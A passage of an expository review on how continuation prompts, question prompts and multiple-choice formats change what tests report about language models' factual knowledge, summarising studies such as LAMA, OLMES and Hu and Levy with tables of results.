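# Continuation prompts and question prompts as tests of what a language model knows

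## Asking a language model for a fact: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. During training it also acquires facts about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers who want to know which facts a model has acquired cannot look them up as they would in a database, because training produces billions of numbers rather than a list of entries. Most therefore use a prompt test, in which they give the model a piece of text, called the prompt, and judge what the model knows from its output.

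There are two basic ways to write such a prompt. A continuation prompt is an unfinished statement that the model completes, such as "The capital of France is". Much of the literature calls it a cloze or completion prompt. A question prompt asks for the fact, such as "What is the capital of France?" The difference hardly matters to a person, but for a language model the two prompts are different strings with different likely continuations, and a model can complete the statement correctly but get the question wrong, or the reverse.

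### From prompt to probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The full set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "wasn't".

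The computation runs in steps. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with an index number, and then with a vector, a row of several hundred or more numbers that represents the token inside the network. A neural network transforms these vectors layer by layer and at the end puts out one probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software then selects a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when a special end token comes up. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that stands before it:

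P(w₁ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

A language model answers a question by the same mechanism it uses to continue any other text. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin explain that it does so because its training text contained many questions followed directly by their answers. The probabilities always sum to one, so some token will rank highest after "The capital of Kiribati is" even if the training text never mentioned Kiribati.

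### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists only of predicting the next token in ordinary text. The resulting model, called a base model, continues a request as a document might, which is often useless to the person who typed it. In the textbook's examples, early GPT models completed "Translate to French: The small dog" with the English words "The small dog crossed the road", and followed a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a similar request about gravity.

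Developers correct this with instruction tuning. They train the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and it learns to predict the tokens of each response from the instruction. Most then add training stages that reward preferred answers and correct reasoning. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chat applications.

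A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the conversation into that sequence, adding special markers that show who is speaking and where a reply should begin. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from the open-model distributor Hugging Face, compares two chat models that were built on the same base model but use quite different markers. It warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message.

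The template matters when comparing formats. If someone types "The capital of France is" into a chat window, the template puts markers around the words to make them a user's message. The model then predicts how a reply to that message would begin, so this is not a bare continuation prompt. To get a continuation from a chat model, a tester can put the unfinished statement at the start of the assistant's reply and let the model continue from there. This is called prefilling.

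### One fact in several formats

The table shows how a tester might put the same fact to a model.

| Format | Text in the prompt | What the tester examines |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished statement | The capital of France is | The next token or tokens |
| Question | What is the capital of France? | The reply |
| Question with an answer cue | Q: What is the capital of France? A: | The text after the cue |
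| True-or-false statement | The capital of France is Paris. True or false? | "True" or "false" |
| Multiple choice, letter format | What is the capital of France? A. Lyon B. Paris C. Nice D. Lille. Answer: | Which letter is most probable |
| Multiple choice, answer scoring | What is the capital of France? | Which of "Lyon", "Paris", "Nice" and "Lille" is most probable as a continuation |

An unfinished statement is the closest format to pretraining text, but a model can continue it in many ways. For example, it can complete "The capital of France is" with "a city on the Seine", which is true but doesn't name the capital. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, consider this ambiguity a particular problem for models later trained to answer questions. They therefore used two versions of the same passage for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one that stops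 just before the answer and one that replaces the last sentence with a direct question.

A base model may continue a bare question with another question, as a quiz sheet would. The "Q: … A:" form reduces that risk by marking where an answer belongs. This cue is often not enough, so testers add worked examples, a practice known as few-shot prompting. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions call for lists of facts, gives base models such examples because without them a tester could not tell missing knowledge from a failure to understand the required format. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples help mainly by showing the task and the form of the output, and even examples with wrong answers can improve performance.

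In the true-or-false format, the prompt already contains an answer, and the model only has to accept or reject it. The tester also needs a false version ("The capital of France is Lyon"), because otherwise a model that always outputs "true" would score perfectly. The wording can vary here too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested one version phrased as a question about whether a given answer is right and another phrased as a statement that it is.

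The term "multiple choice" covers two different procedures. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a question about renewable energy. In the letter format, the prompt lists coal, oil, solar and natural gas, labelled A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters. In answer scoring, the prompt omits the list, and the tester compares the probabilities of "Coal", "Oil", "Solar" and "Natural Gas" as continuations of the question. In both procedures the tester supplies the right answer along with some wrong ones, so the model never has to produce the answer itself.

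Each format thus requires the model to do something besides recall the fact: match a letter to an option, judge a claim, or recognize that a reply is due. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for the limits of model knowledge, concludes more generally that a single prompt confounds stored knowledge with instruction following.

### Three ways of marking an answer

The oldest way to grade generated text is to compare it with a reference answer. Exact match accepts an output only if it matches the reference word for word, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers that two models gave to open questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers they judged correct (42%) and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any output that contains the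 reference, reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes a similar problem in multiple choice, where a rigid rule may fail to extract the letter when the model writes out its choice, as in "The correct answer is (c)".

Such errors can distort a comparison of formats. A continuation prompt tends to yield just the word "Paris", while a chat model may answer the question with a full sentence. A tester who uses exact match could then report a difference in knowledge that comes entirely from the marking.

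Ranking by probability avoids generated text altogether. The tester fixes a set of candidates, computes the probability of each one as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the highest as the model's choice. Because probabilities multiply, a long candidate usually ends up with a lower total than a short one. Lee and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, n, in the candidate a:

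score(a) = (1/n) × log P(a | prompt)

Ranking a fixed list of answers by their probability gives the same result on every run and doesn't require extracting an answer from generated text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) argues that the method also suits base models, which may rank the right answer highest without being able to write a usable reply. But it only compares the answers on the tester's list. "Paris" can rank above three other cities with a probability of 3%, even though the model would have written something else when generating freely.

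The third way is to have another model mark the answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a grading model the question, the free answer and a reference answer, and the model decides whether the two answers match. They measured agreement with the correct marks by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On mathematics problems, a small grader with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. A far larger model reached 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. On two benchmarks of academic questions, graders with a reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

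Grading models now usually mark the answers to short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,000 such questions to models without access to search, and a grading model sorts the replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The third label is useful because declining to answer doesn't show the same thing as giving a wrong answer. Some replies are still hard for the grader to classify, including approximate numbers, hedged answers and correct answers with extra claims attached. A grader may also reject correct answers that are missing from its reference list. Feng and colleagues tested three grading models on a second set of answers and found that they failed to give between 16% and 20% of the credit due to correct answers.

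### LAMA and the lower bound

Testing factual knowledge with prompts became a research field in 2019, with tests that used unfinished statements. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) compared language models with knowledge bases, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Its test, LAMA, has one handwritten template for each relation. For birthplaces the template is "[S] was born in [O]"; the tester fills in the subject, blanks out the object and has the model rank about 21,000 single tokens for the gap. The paper counts a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing object. There was no settled definition of knowledge at the time, and *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of knowledge that models hold but do not express, still found none.

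The main model in these experiments was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT predicts missing words from the text on both sides of a gap, so fill-in-the-blank sentences matched its training. LAMA also turned questions into statements, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by" followed by a blank. Asking models questions directly looked much less promising at the time. GPT-2, a left-to-right model released in 2019, had correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in one well-known collection.

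On the largest part of LAMA, about 34,000 facts across 41 relations, BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, ranked the right object first in 31.1% of cases. It reached 68.0% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, such as countries and capitals, but 24.7% on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects.

Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates gave better or worse results for the same relation, and argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They reasoned that a model may have learned a fact from sentences unlike the tester's template. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and used the connecting words as new prompts.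 They produced others by translating existing prompts into German and back.

One example is DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT assigned Intel a probability of about 35% and Microsoft about 11%. After "DirectX is created by", Microsoft narrowly ranked first. Across the whole test, using the best single wording for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of wordings raised it to 39.6%. Some individual gains were very large. For religion, "who converted to" beat the original "is affiliated with the … religion" by 60 percentage points. When a fact counted as known if any wording retrieved it, overall accuracy rose to 52.6%.

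Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, review studies that optimized prompts automatically or collected paraphrases. They report that models of the BERT family typically gave inconsistent answers when the wording changed. *BEAR* (2024) replaced sentences containing a blank with complete statements, one for each possible answer, and ranked the statements by probability. This allowed answers of any length and made it possible to use the same test for left-to-right models and BERT.

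The lower-bound reading has remained influential. On this reading, the number of facts a model gets right in a test is a lower bound on the number it knows. This holds if the model knows every fact it gets right, in which case better prompts can only bring the estimate closer to the truth.

A model may fail because of the prompt's wording. The reading allows for this, but people who use the scores often forget it and treat a low score as a measure of ignorance. Wording may even affect how models rank. With the handwritten templates, Jiang and colleagues found BERT one point behind ERNIE, a related model with added information about entities; with their best combined prompts, the gap was 4.2 points. A model may also store a fact that it can reproduce only in wording close to the training text.

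The other weak point is more damaging because it concerns the condition itself, that a success reflects knowledge. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT could have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the fact. Many answers were also easy to guess. More than half the answers for native language were French, and a rule that always gave the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0% on the test where BERT-base scored 31.1%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, that rule fell to 2.2% and BERT-base to 22.8%, and their best combined prompts added 3.8 points instead of 8.5. Prompt optimization can make the problem worse because, as Safavi and Koutra note, it may fit the prompts to the distribution of answers in the test. The supposed lower bound then rises with the score, even though the test has found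 no more facts that the model knows.

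## What changes in the next-word prediction when a sentence becomes a question

"Astrid Lindgren was born in" and "In which country was Astrid Lindgren born?" are about the same fact, but a language model computes a separate next-token distribution for each. Turning a continuation prompt into a question prompt changes which kinds of answer fit, whether the text calls for a reply, how that reply is likely to begin, and which words come directly before it. Any of these changes can move the right answer up or down the ranking of possible next tokens, even though what the model has learned stays the same.

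### The kind of answer

The sentence "Astrid Lindgren was born in" can continue with "Sweden", "Vimmerby", "1907" or "a", as in "a farmhouse". All of these are natural, and they compete for the same total of probability. The probability of "Sweden" is therefore a product of two quantities:

P("Sweden" | prompt) = P(a country comes next | prompt) × P("Sweden" | prompt, a country comes next)

Only the second factor reflects what the model has learned about Lindgren's country of birth. Suppose a model assigns 28% probability to "1907" and 30% to countries, with 90% of the countries' share going to Sweden. Sweden then gets 27% and ranks below "1907", even though all other countries together get only 3%.

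Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the Lindgren example and deal with the ambiguity by counting a prediction as an attempt at the fact only if it has a valid type, such as a place name where the prompt concerns a location. This filter excludes "the", "a" and "with". They also consider a model's three most probable tokens instead of only the first. The filter keeps a tester from taking "a" as evidence that the model lacks the fact, but it can't show which country the model would have named.

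Another remedy is to name the type of answer in the statement. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for studying how models acquire knowledge from their training text, used a language model to rewrite questions as unfinished statements and told it to keep any such label. A question about which network broadcasts a comedy show became "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". If the statement ended at "airs on", "Fridays" would fit as well as "HBO". The rewriting rules of *PPU-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for removing selected facts from models, prohibit phrases such as "known for" and "associated with" because too many answers would complete them.

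Questions can be vague too. "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" rules out the year, but either the town or the country would be a correct answer. For a fair comparison, the question and the continuation prompt must be equally precise, for example "In which country was Astrid Lindgren born?" and "Astrid Lindgren was born in the country of".

### The start of the reply

A question narrows the answer, but the model has to treat the text as a request. Even when it does, it can begin a correct reply in many ways, such as "Sweden", "She was born in Sweden" or "Astrid Lindgren came from Sweden". Several of the competing next tokens therefore lead to the same answer, whereas after an unfinished statement they mostly lead to different ones. A tester who reads only the next token may find "She" at the top and record a failure, even though the model would have gone on to name the right country.

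Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reduce this problem by adding "My answer is" after each question and measuring the next-word probabilities after that phrase. The question prompt then effectively ends as a continuation prompt. Letting the model write its whole reply also works if the scoring method can handle full sentences.

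### The last words before the answer

An unfinished statement tends to end in a word such as "is" or "in", while a question ends in a question mark or a cue such as "A:". The ending alone can affect whether a model produces a fact it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts, all written as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". When prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:", the model produced the right capital in 0.2% of cases. Replacing the colon with "is" raised this to 81.4%.

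Across sixteen request forms, accuracy rose with the number of words at the end of the request that matched the training sentence. It was 2% with one matching word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request did not change which forms worked.

These values are probably extreme because the model was trained on each fact in only one sentence pattern. Real training text about Paris comes in many patterns, so a larger model can draw on more endings. But the experiment shows how comparing formats can mislead. A tester who turns a statement into a question usually also replaces "is" with "A:", and cannot tell from the scores which change made the difference.

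### Asking about a sentence instead of continuing it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether a model's answers about a text match the probabilities it assigns to that text. Their baseline, the direct method, was to read those probabilities without asking the model anything. They compared it with three prompts that ask for a metalinguistic judgment, their term for a judgment about a piece of language.

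In the direct version of the first experiment, the researchers give the model "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and measure the probability it assigns to "wings" as the next word. The simple question prompt puts a question before this fragment, asking which word is most likely to come next. The instruction prompt instead begins with an order addressed to "a helpful writing assistant". The complex question prompt introduces the fragment as the beginning of an English sentence, then asks for the best next word and ends with "Answer:". The other experiments adapt these prompts to their own tasks.

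| Experiment | Material | Direct method | Task in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news openings | Probability of the actual last word | Give the next word |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which ending is more probable | Choose the likelier of two words |
| Sentence judgment | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Which sentence is more probable | Judge one sentence at a time |
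| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable | Choose the better of two sentences |

Hu and Levy ran these experiments on six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best with the instruction prompt, and the two davinci models did relatively well with a prompt when choosing between two words. Putting both sentences in the prompt, instead of asking about one at a time, raised accuracy for every model that performed above chance.

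They also checked whether the methods agreed on individual items. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the direct method and the prompt each favoured the right option, and correlated the two. For word prediction, they correlated the probabilities of the actual last word. Broadly, the correlation weakened as the prompts became less direct, from the simple question to the complex one, and as the task moved from word prediction to comparing sentences.

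Part of the drop may come from the prompt's ending. In word prediction, the simple question ends with the last words of the fragment, while the complex question ends with "Answer:". Jang and colleagues found that such a change can be decisive, but Hu and Levy did not vary the ending separately.

The models are old, and the researchers gave them no worked examples. Most of the tasks test grammar and plausibility rather than knowledge of the world. The 384 factual sentences come closest to testing such knowledge, but even there the prompt asks which word comes next instead of asking a direct question, such as how many wings a butterfly has. The methods also did not always rank in the same order. In a preliminary test of text-davinci-003 in Chinese, the direct method reached an accuracy of 0.6 on sentence comparison, while the prompts reached 0.8.

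Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. They suggest a parallel with the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. On this view, a model's sentence probabilities represent its competence and its answers to prompts represent its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that people may correct a slip when they have more time, but extra time does nothing for a model, so its errors are failures of competence. Katzir is right that the model has no better calculation that more time would let it finish. But sentence probabilities and answers to prompts both come from next-token distributions, computed from different texts, and information that affects one distribution may not affect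 the other.

Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and eight prompts. Both methods were accurate but agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's κ of around 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two accurate methods can have a low κ because they would often agree by chance. If each is right on 90% of items and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items but have a κ of 0.

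Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger models did better when prompted. So the advantage Hu and Levy found for direct measurement does not hold for all models. The finding that the two methods agree only weakly has held up better, at least for questions about grammar.

### Asking for the fact itself

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023) come closer to an ordinary test of factual knowledge in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*. They tested twelve models on which countries 931 places belong to, presenting each fact as an unfinished statement ("[X] is located in"), as a question ("Which country is [X] situated in?") and as a claim to label true or false. Each format had seven paraphrases. They checked the output by hand when a model completed the statement with a whole sentence instead of a name.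 The table gives accuracy in percent, with separate columns for true and false claims.

| Model | Unfinished statement | Question | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-560m | 14.7 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
| BLOOMZ-1b1 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Galactica-1b3 | 2.4 | 46.4 | 86.1 | 12.3 |
| OPT-2b7 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 75.8 | 22.1 |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 20.5 | 30.7 | 58.3 | 82.0 |
| Vicuna-7b | 34.9 | 73.3 | 91.2 | 85.7 |
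| BLOOMZ-7b1 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 88.3 | 65.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 51.5 | 31.0 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Vicuna-13b | 39.0 | 78.2 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| WizardLM-13b | 34.7 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 93.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 | 46.4 | 79.5 | 73.6 |
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 67.9 | 87.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |

Eleven of the twelve models did better with the question, often by a wide margin. Instruction tuning can't fully explain this, because the only two base models, Galactica and OPT, gained 44 and 27 points. A likelier cause is that the question specifies the kind of answer. It contains the word "country", while "Cunter is located in", about a village in Switzerland, can just as well continue with a canton or a valley. Wang and colleagues did not test a statement that names the type, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference comes from asking and how much from being more specific. Even the direction of the effect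 depends on the model, since Flan-T5-XXL lost 20 points with the question.

In the true-or-false format, BLOOMZ-1b1 rejected almost every claim, whether true or false. For each of the four smallest models, the last two columns average between 49% and 51%, which is about chance. Yet OPT-2b7 named the right country for 56% of the questions. A tester using only the true-or-false format would have found no sign of that knowledge.

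One can also vary only whether a sentence asks, states or orders (its grammatical mood). Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote matching sets of ten prompts in each mood, such as "Do you find this movie review positive?", "You find this movie review positive." and "Tell me if you find this movie review positive." They tested five models with up to 30 billion parameters on judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions.

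Questions and orders generally worked better than statements, but neither was consistently better than the other. Some differences were large. OPT 1.3b classified short film comments with 65% accuracy after a statement, 77% after an order and 88% after a question. But on longer film reviews, it did worse with questions (58%) than with statements (72%). On the two question-answering datasets, questions beat statements in five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and the largest gap was six points.

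The statements in this study are complete sentences, so they are not continuation prompts. Every prompt, whatever its mood, also ended with the answer choices and "Answer:". The study is a useful check on the others because it kept the last words and the possible answers constant, and mood then mattered little for question answering. The evidence is limited, though, because three of the five models scored only slightly above chance on one of the two datasets, so changing the mood could not have lowered their accuracy much there. Leidinger and colleagues also found no general link between accuracy and how probable a prompt's wording was, although they had expected prompts that resemble ordinary text to do best.

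*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and covers far more models. It tested 95 models in two ways on 88,910 multiple-choice questions, many of them about school science and common knowledge. In the first, the model saw the question with its options and had to give the answer. In the second, the model was given only statements, without the question. A separate language model had turned each option into a full statement, and the researchers picked the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging log probabilities per token, and a lower value means more probable text.

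Accuracy with statements rose slowly with model size and levelled off early. Accuracy with question prompts started lower for many small models, then rose steeply and ended far higher. Instruction-tuned models became more accurate with question prompts than with statements at smaller sizes than base models did, although tuning hardly changed their accuracy with statements.

This matches the effect of size that Song and colleagues found for grammar, but it doesn't mean that large models know facts only when asked. The prompted version lets the model compare the options, which it can't do when it scores each statement separately. When Bondielli and colleagues scored the options by probability with the question and all the options still in the context, accuracy rose with size much as it did for prompting. The information in the context is therefore a more likely cause than the switch from scoring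 text to generating it. Perplexity is also an imprecise measure of one fact because it averages over every word in the statement, and for most models the two best-ranked statements were almost tied.

Comparisons between a completed statement and a chat reply often change the model as well as the wording. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) therefore includes a run that gives the instruction-tuned models the same completion prompt as their base versions.

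### When the prompt already contains an answer

Phrasing can also have a very large effect in a different kind of test. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They recorded whether each model gave a higher probability to the memorized answer, Warsaw, or to the one in the prompt, London. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, had up to 32 billion parameters, and received plain text without a chat template.

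The researchers tried five endings after the false statement, with 2,000 prompts for each ending and model. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the results for three of them were:

| Ending | Memorized capital ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Q: What is the capital of X? A: | 0% |
| The capital of X is | 71% |
| Of course, the capital of X is | 95% |

The 95-percentage-point swing that the study reports is the difference between the question and the version with "Of course". The difference between the question and the bare continuation is still 71 points. Qwen3-32B's share of memorized answers rose from 2% with the question to 95% with "Of course". In the older GPT-2 family, the share varied by only 7 to 16 points across the five endings.

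These percentages depend on whether the model follows the prompt or its training, so they don't measure recall. In a plain test, the model has only its training to draw on, and a wrong answer raises the suspicion that it lacks the fact. Here, stating the falsehood twice made every Pythia model follow it in 85% to 97% of cases, though this cannot have changed what the models had learned about capitals. Following the prompt may not even be a mistake, because a statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the right answer is the one in the passage. This may be why the question favoured London so strongly, though Fouilhé and colleagues leave open which features of the wording are responsible.

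The study did include a test without the false statement. In that test, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters completed at least 85% of the capitals correctly, so a model can score 0% in the conflict test and still know most of them. On book authorship, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models scored 0% even without a conflict, so their errors when the prompt names a false author probably reflect missing knowledge. This test used only continuation prompts, so the study cannot show how much of Qwen3-14B's 71-point gap between question and continuation would remain if the prompt had never mentioned London.

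## Choosing a letter or scoring each answer: two ways to mark a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question fixes the possible answers in advance, so a model cannot go wrong by giving a date when the tester wanted a place. The tester still has to choose between asking the model for a letter and scoring each answer, and the same model can appear to know much more under one method than the other.

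### One question in both formats

The table shows an invented question in the layout that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) prescribe in *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models.

| | Letter format | Answer scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model sees | Question: What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne D. Perth Answer: | Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: |
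| Strings the tester scores | "A", "B", "C", "D" | "Sydney", "Canberra", "Melbourne", "Perth" |

In the real prompt, each option and the word "Answer:" start on a new line. Most tokenizers treat an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens, so OLMES puts a space before each letter in the list to make the label and the letter after "Answer:" the same token.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that in the letter format, the model has to work out that the answer is Canberra and then match that to "B". Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the matching step symbol binding and found that GPT-3 could be poor at it. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order, GPT-3 chose "A", for pizza. When they moved French beans to the top, it still chose "A", which now stood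 for French beans.

To measure symbol binding, they put each question to a model with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and recorded how often the model chose its most frequent answer, whatever its letter. A model that always picks "A" scores 25%. On 100 school science questions, GPT-2 stayed close to that level. GPT-3 did better, but was only about half as consistent as Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code.

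The difference had a large effect on accuracy. On the full set of 500 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-3 scored 41.4% by letter and 57.4% with the best form of answer scoring. Codex scored 83.0% by letter and 65.6% by answer scoring. Training on code is unlikely to have taught Codex much school science, and its answer-scoring result was only eight points higher than GPT-3's. Most of GPT-3's shortfall in the letter format therefore probably came from trouble using the letters.

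Answer scoring needs no labels, but the model must give a high probability to the tester's exact wording. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense in this format, because the prompt doesn't include the other options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores their full text, so the model can compare them without having to match them to letters. According to Gu and colleagues, hybrid results usually fall between those of the other two formats.

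### When models learn the letter format

Answer scoring became common with GPT-3 in 2020, because it gave much better results than letters. As models improved, developers began switching to letters, often without renaming the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard that used answer scoring and 78.6% in Meta's own report, which used letters. Both tests included 25 worked examples.

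Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES to end this kind of confusion. They tested 15 base models in both formats, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the accuracy of five of these models in percent. MMLU consists of exam questions from 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on either benchmark.

| Model | MMLU, letter | MMLU, answer scoring | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, answer scoring |
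|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4 | 37.7 | 26.6 | 44.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 | 27.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2 | 44.4 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 51.1 | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 | 60.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |

The first two models' results are hard to tell from guessing when they choose a letter, although scoring each answer shows that they have learned something. Answer scoring misses much of what the strongest model can do.

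The same study also tested OLMo-7B-0424 during its training. The model's MMLU score by letter stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while answer scoring was already giving a useful signal. After that the letter score rose above the answer score, which levelled off. The model had begun to learn the test format at that point, but someone who saw only the letter results might conclude that it had begun to learn the subject matter. Other models don't necessarily learn the format after the same amount of training. The earlier OLMo-7B, which is the same size, finished its training with a letter score of 28.3%, while the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B reached 40.4%.

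OLMES therefore requires both formats and reports the better score for each model and benchmark. Choosing the higher score inflates results slightly through luck. If a model guesses at random in both formats on 1,000 four-option questions, its higher score will average less than a percentage point above the 25% expected from guessing.

The later study by Qian and colleagues supports the same division. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and three larger multilingual models. Answer scoring tracked the small models' progress better, and the letter format became more competitive as model size increased. The choice of format can affect which text developers use to train a large model, because they often compare text collections by training small models on them first. Two test procedures ranked six Norwegian models in largely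 opposite orders, and the collection that came first under one came last under the other. The procedures also differed in how they calculated and combined scores, so the format may not be the only cause.

### Competing wordings and common names

Answer scoring has its own weakness, because different wordings of one answer share its probability and the tester counts only the wording on the list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), which named the problem, gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", and one of the wrong ones is "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that is not on the list. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher even though most of the probability went to a kind of bath.

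Scoring each answer also favors common strings over rare ones. Canberra has few other names that would share its probability, but "Sydney" appears far more often in ordinary text, so a model may give it a higher probability after many questions about Australia, including the one about its capital.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings of the same answer could change a result. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose. Competition can matter only if the leftover probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two options.

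Showing the options in the prompt reduced the probability that went to text other than the listed answers. With lettered options and one worked example, all six models tested put nearly all their probability on the options. Accuracy did not always rise with it. OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, two base models, were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, even though the listed answers then received the least probability. Competition between different wordings of an answer therefore cannot fully explain low scores.

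### Two corrections to the scores

Length normalisation, which averages an answer's log probability over its tokens, is the more common correction, but it can overcorrect. For example, a model asked for the capital of Peru might give "Lima", a single token, a probability of 0.15. It might give "Buenos" 0.04 and then "Aires" 0.99, so the two-token answer "Buenos Aires" has a total probability of about 0.04. Normalising by tokens amounts to comparing 0.15 with the square root of 0.04, which is 0.20. "Buenos Aires" scores higher because "Aires" is almost certain after "Buenos".

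Some testers divide by the number of characters instead. Gu and colleagues point out that this can shift the balance between "yes" and "no" merely because "yes" has one more letter, so they use no length correction for yes-or-no questions.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalisation may work partly because longer answers tend to be rarer. Their own method corrects for rarity directly. It compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "Answer:":

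score(a) = P(a | question) / P(a | neutral lead-in)

The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. Here it is with invented numbers for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | After the question | After the lead-in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
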